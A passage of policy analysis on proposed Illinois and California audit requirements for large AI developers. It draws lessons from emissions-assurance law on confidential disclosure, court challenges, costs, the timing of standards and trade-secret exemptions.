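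A state might also ask for the figures in confidence, as Chan and colleagues suggested for some of their metrics. That would probably help, but the law could still fail in court. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names private. The Ninth Circuit's decision also doesn't bind courts in Illinois, which is in a different circuit.

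The cost argument against emissions assurance applies poorly to AI audits. Emissions laws reached thousands of companies, some of them fairly small, whereas Illinois's audit duty applies only to the largest AI developers. An audit costing several million dollars a year would be a trivial expense for most of them. But with so few companies covered, each exemption does more harm. Excusing one of six developers would remove a sixth of the reports, and possibly a much larger share of the compute.

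Europe's experience with timing may be more relevant. The EU required assurance before it had an assurance standard, companies complained about inconsistent checks, and lawmakers then required less. Illinois and California could repeat this in 2028 if audits begin without common criteria. A developer that received a harsh opinion under vague rules could reasonably complain, and legislators would probably find it easier to weaken the audit than to settle what counts as safety research.

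The 2026 European directive lets companies leave out trade secrets and some commercially damaging information, but the omission is itself subject to assurance. This concession might be worth copying in an AI law. A developer could withhold its detailed compute split if a practitioner who had seen the split confirmed that it met the legal test for secrecy.
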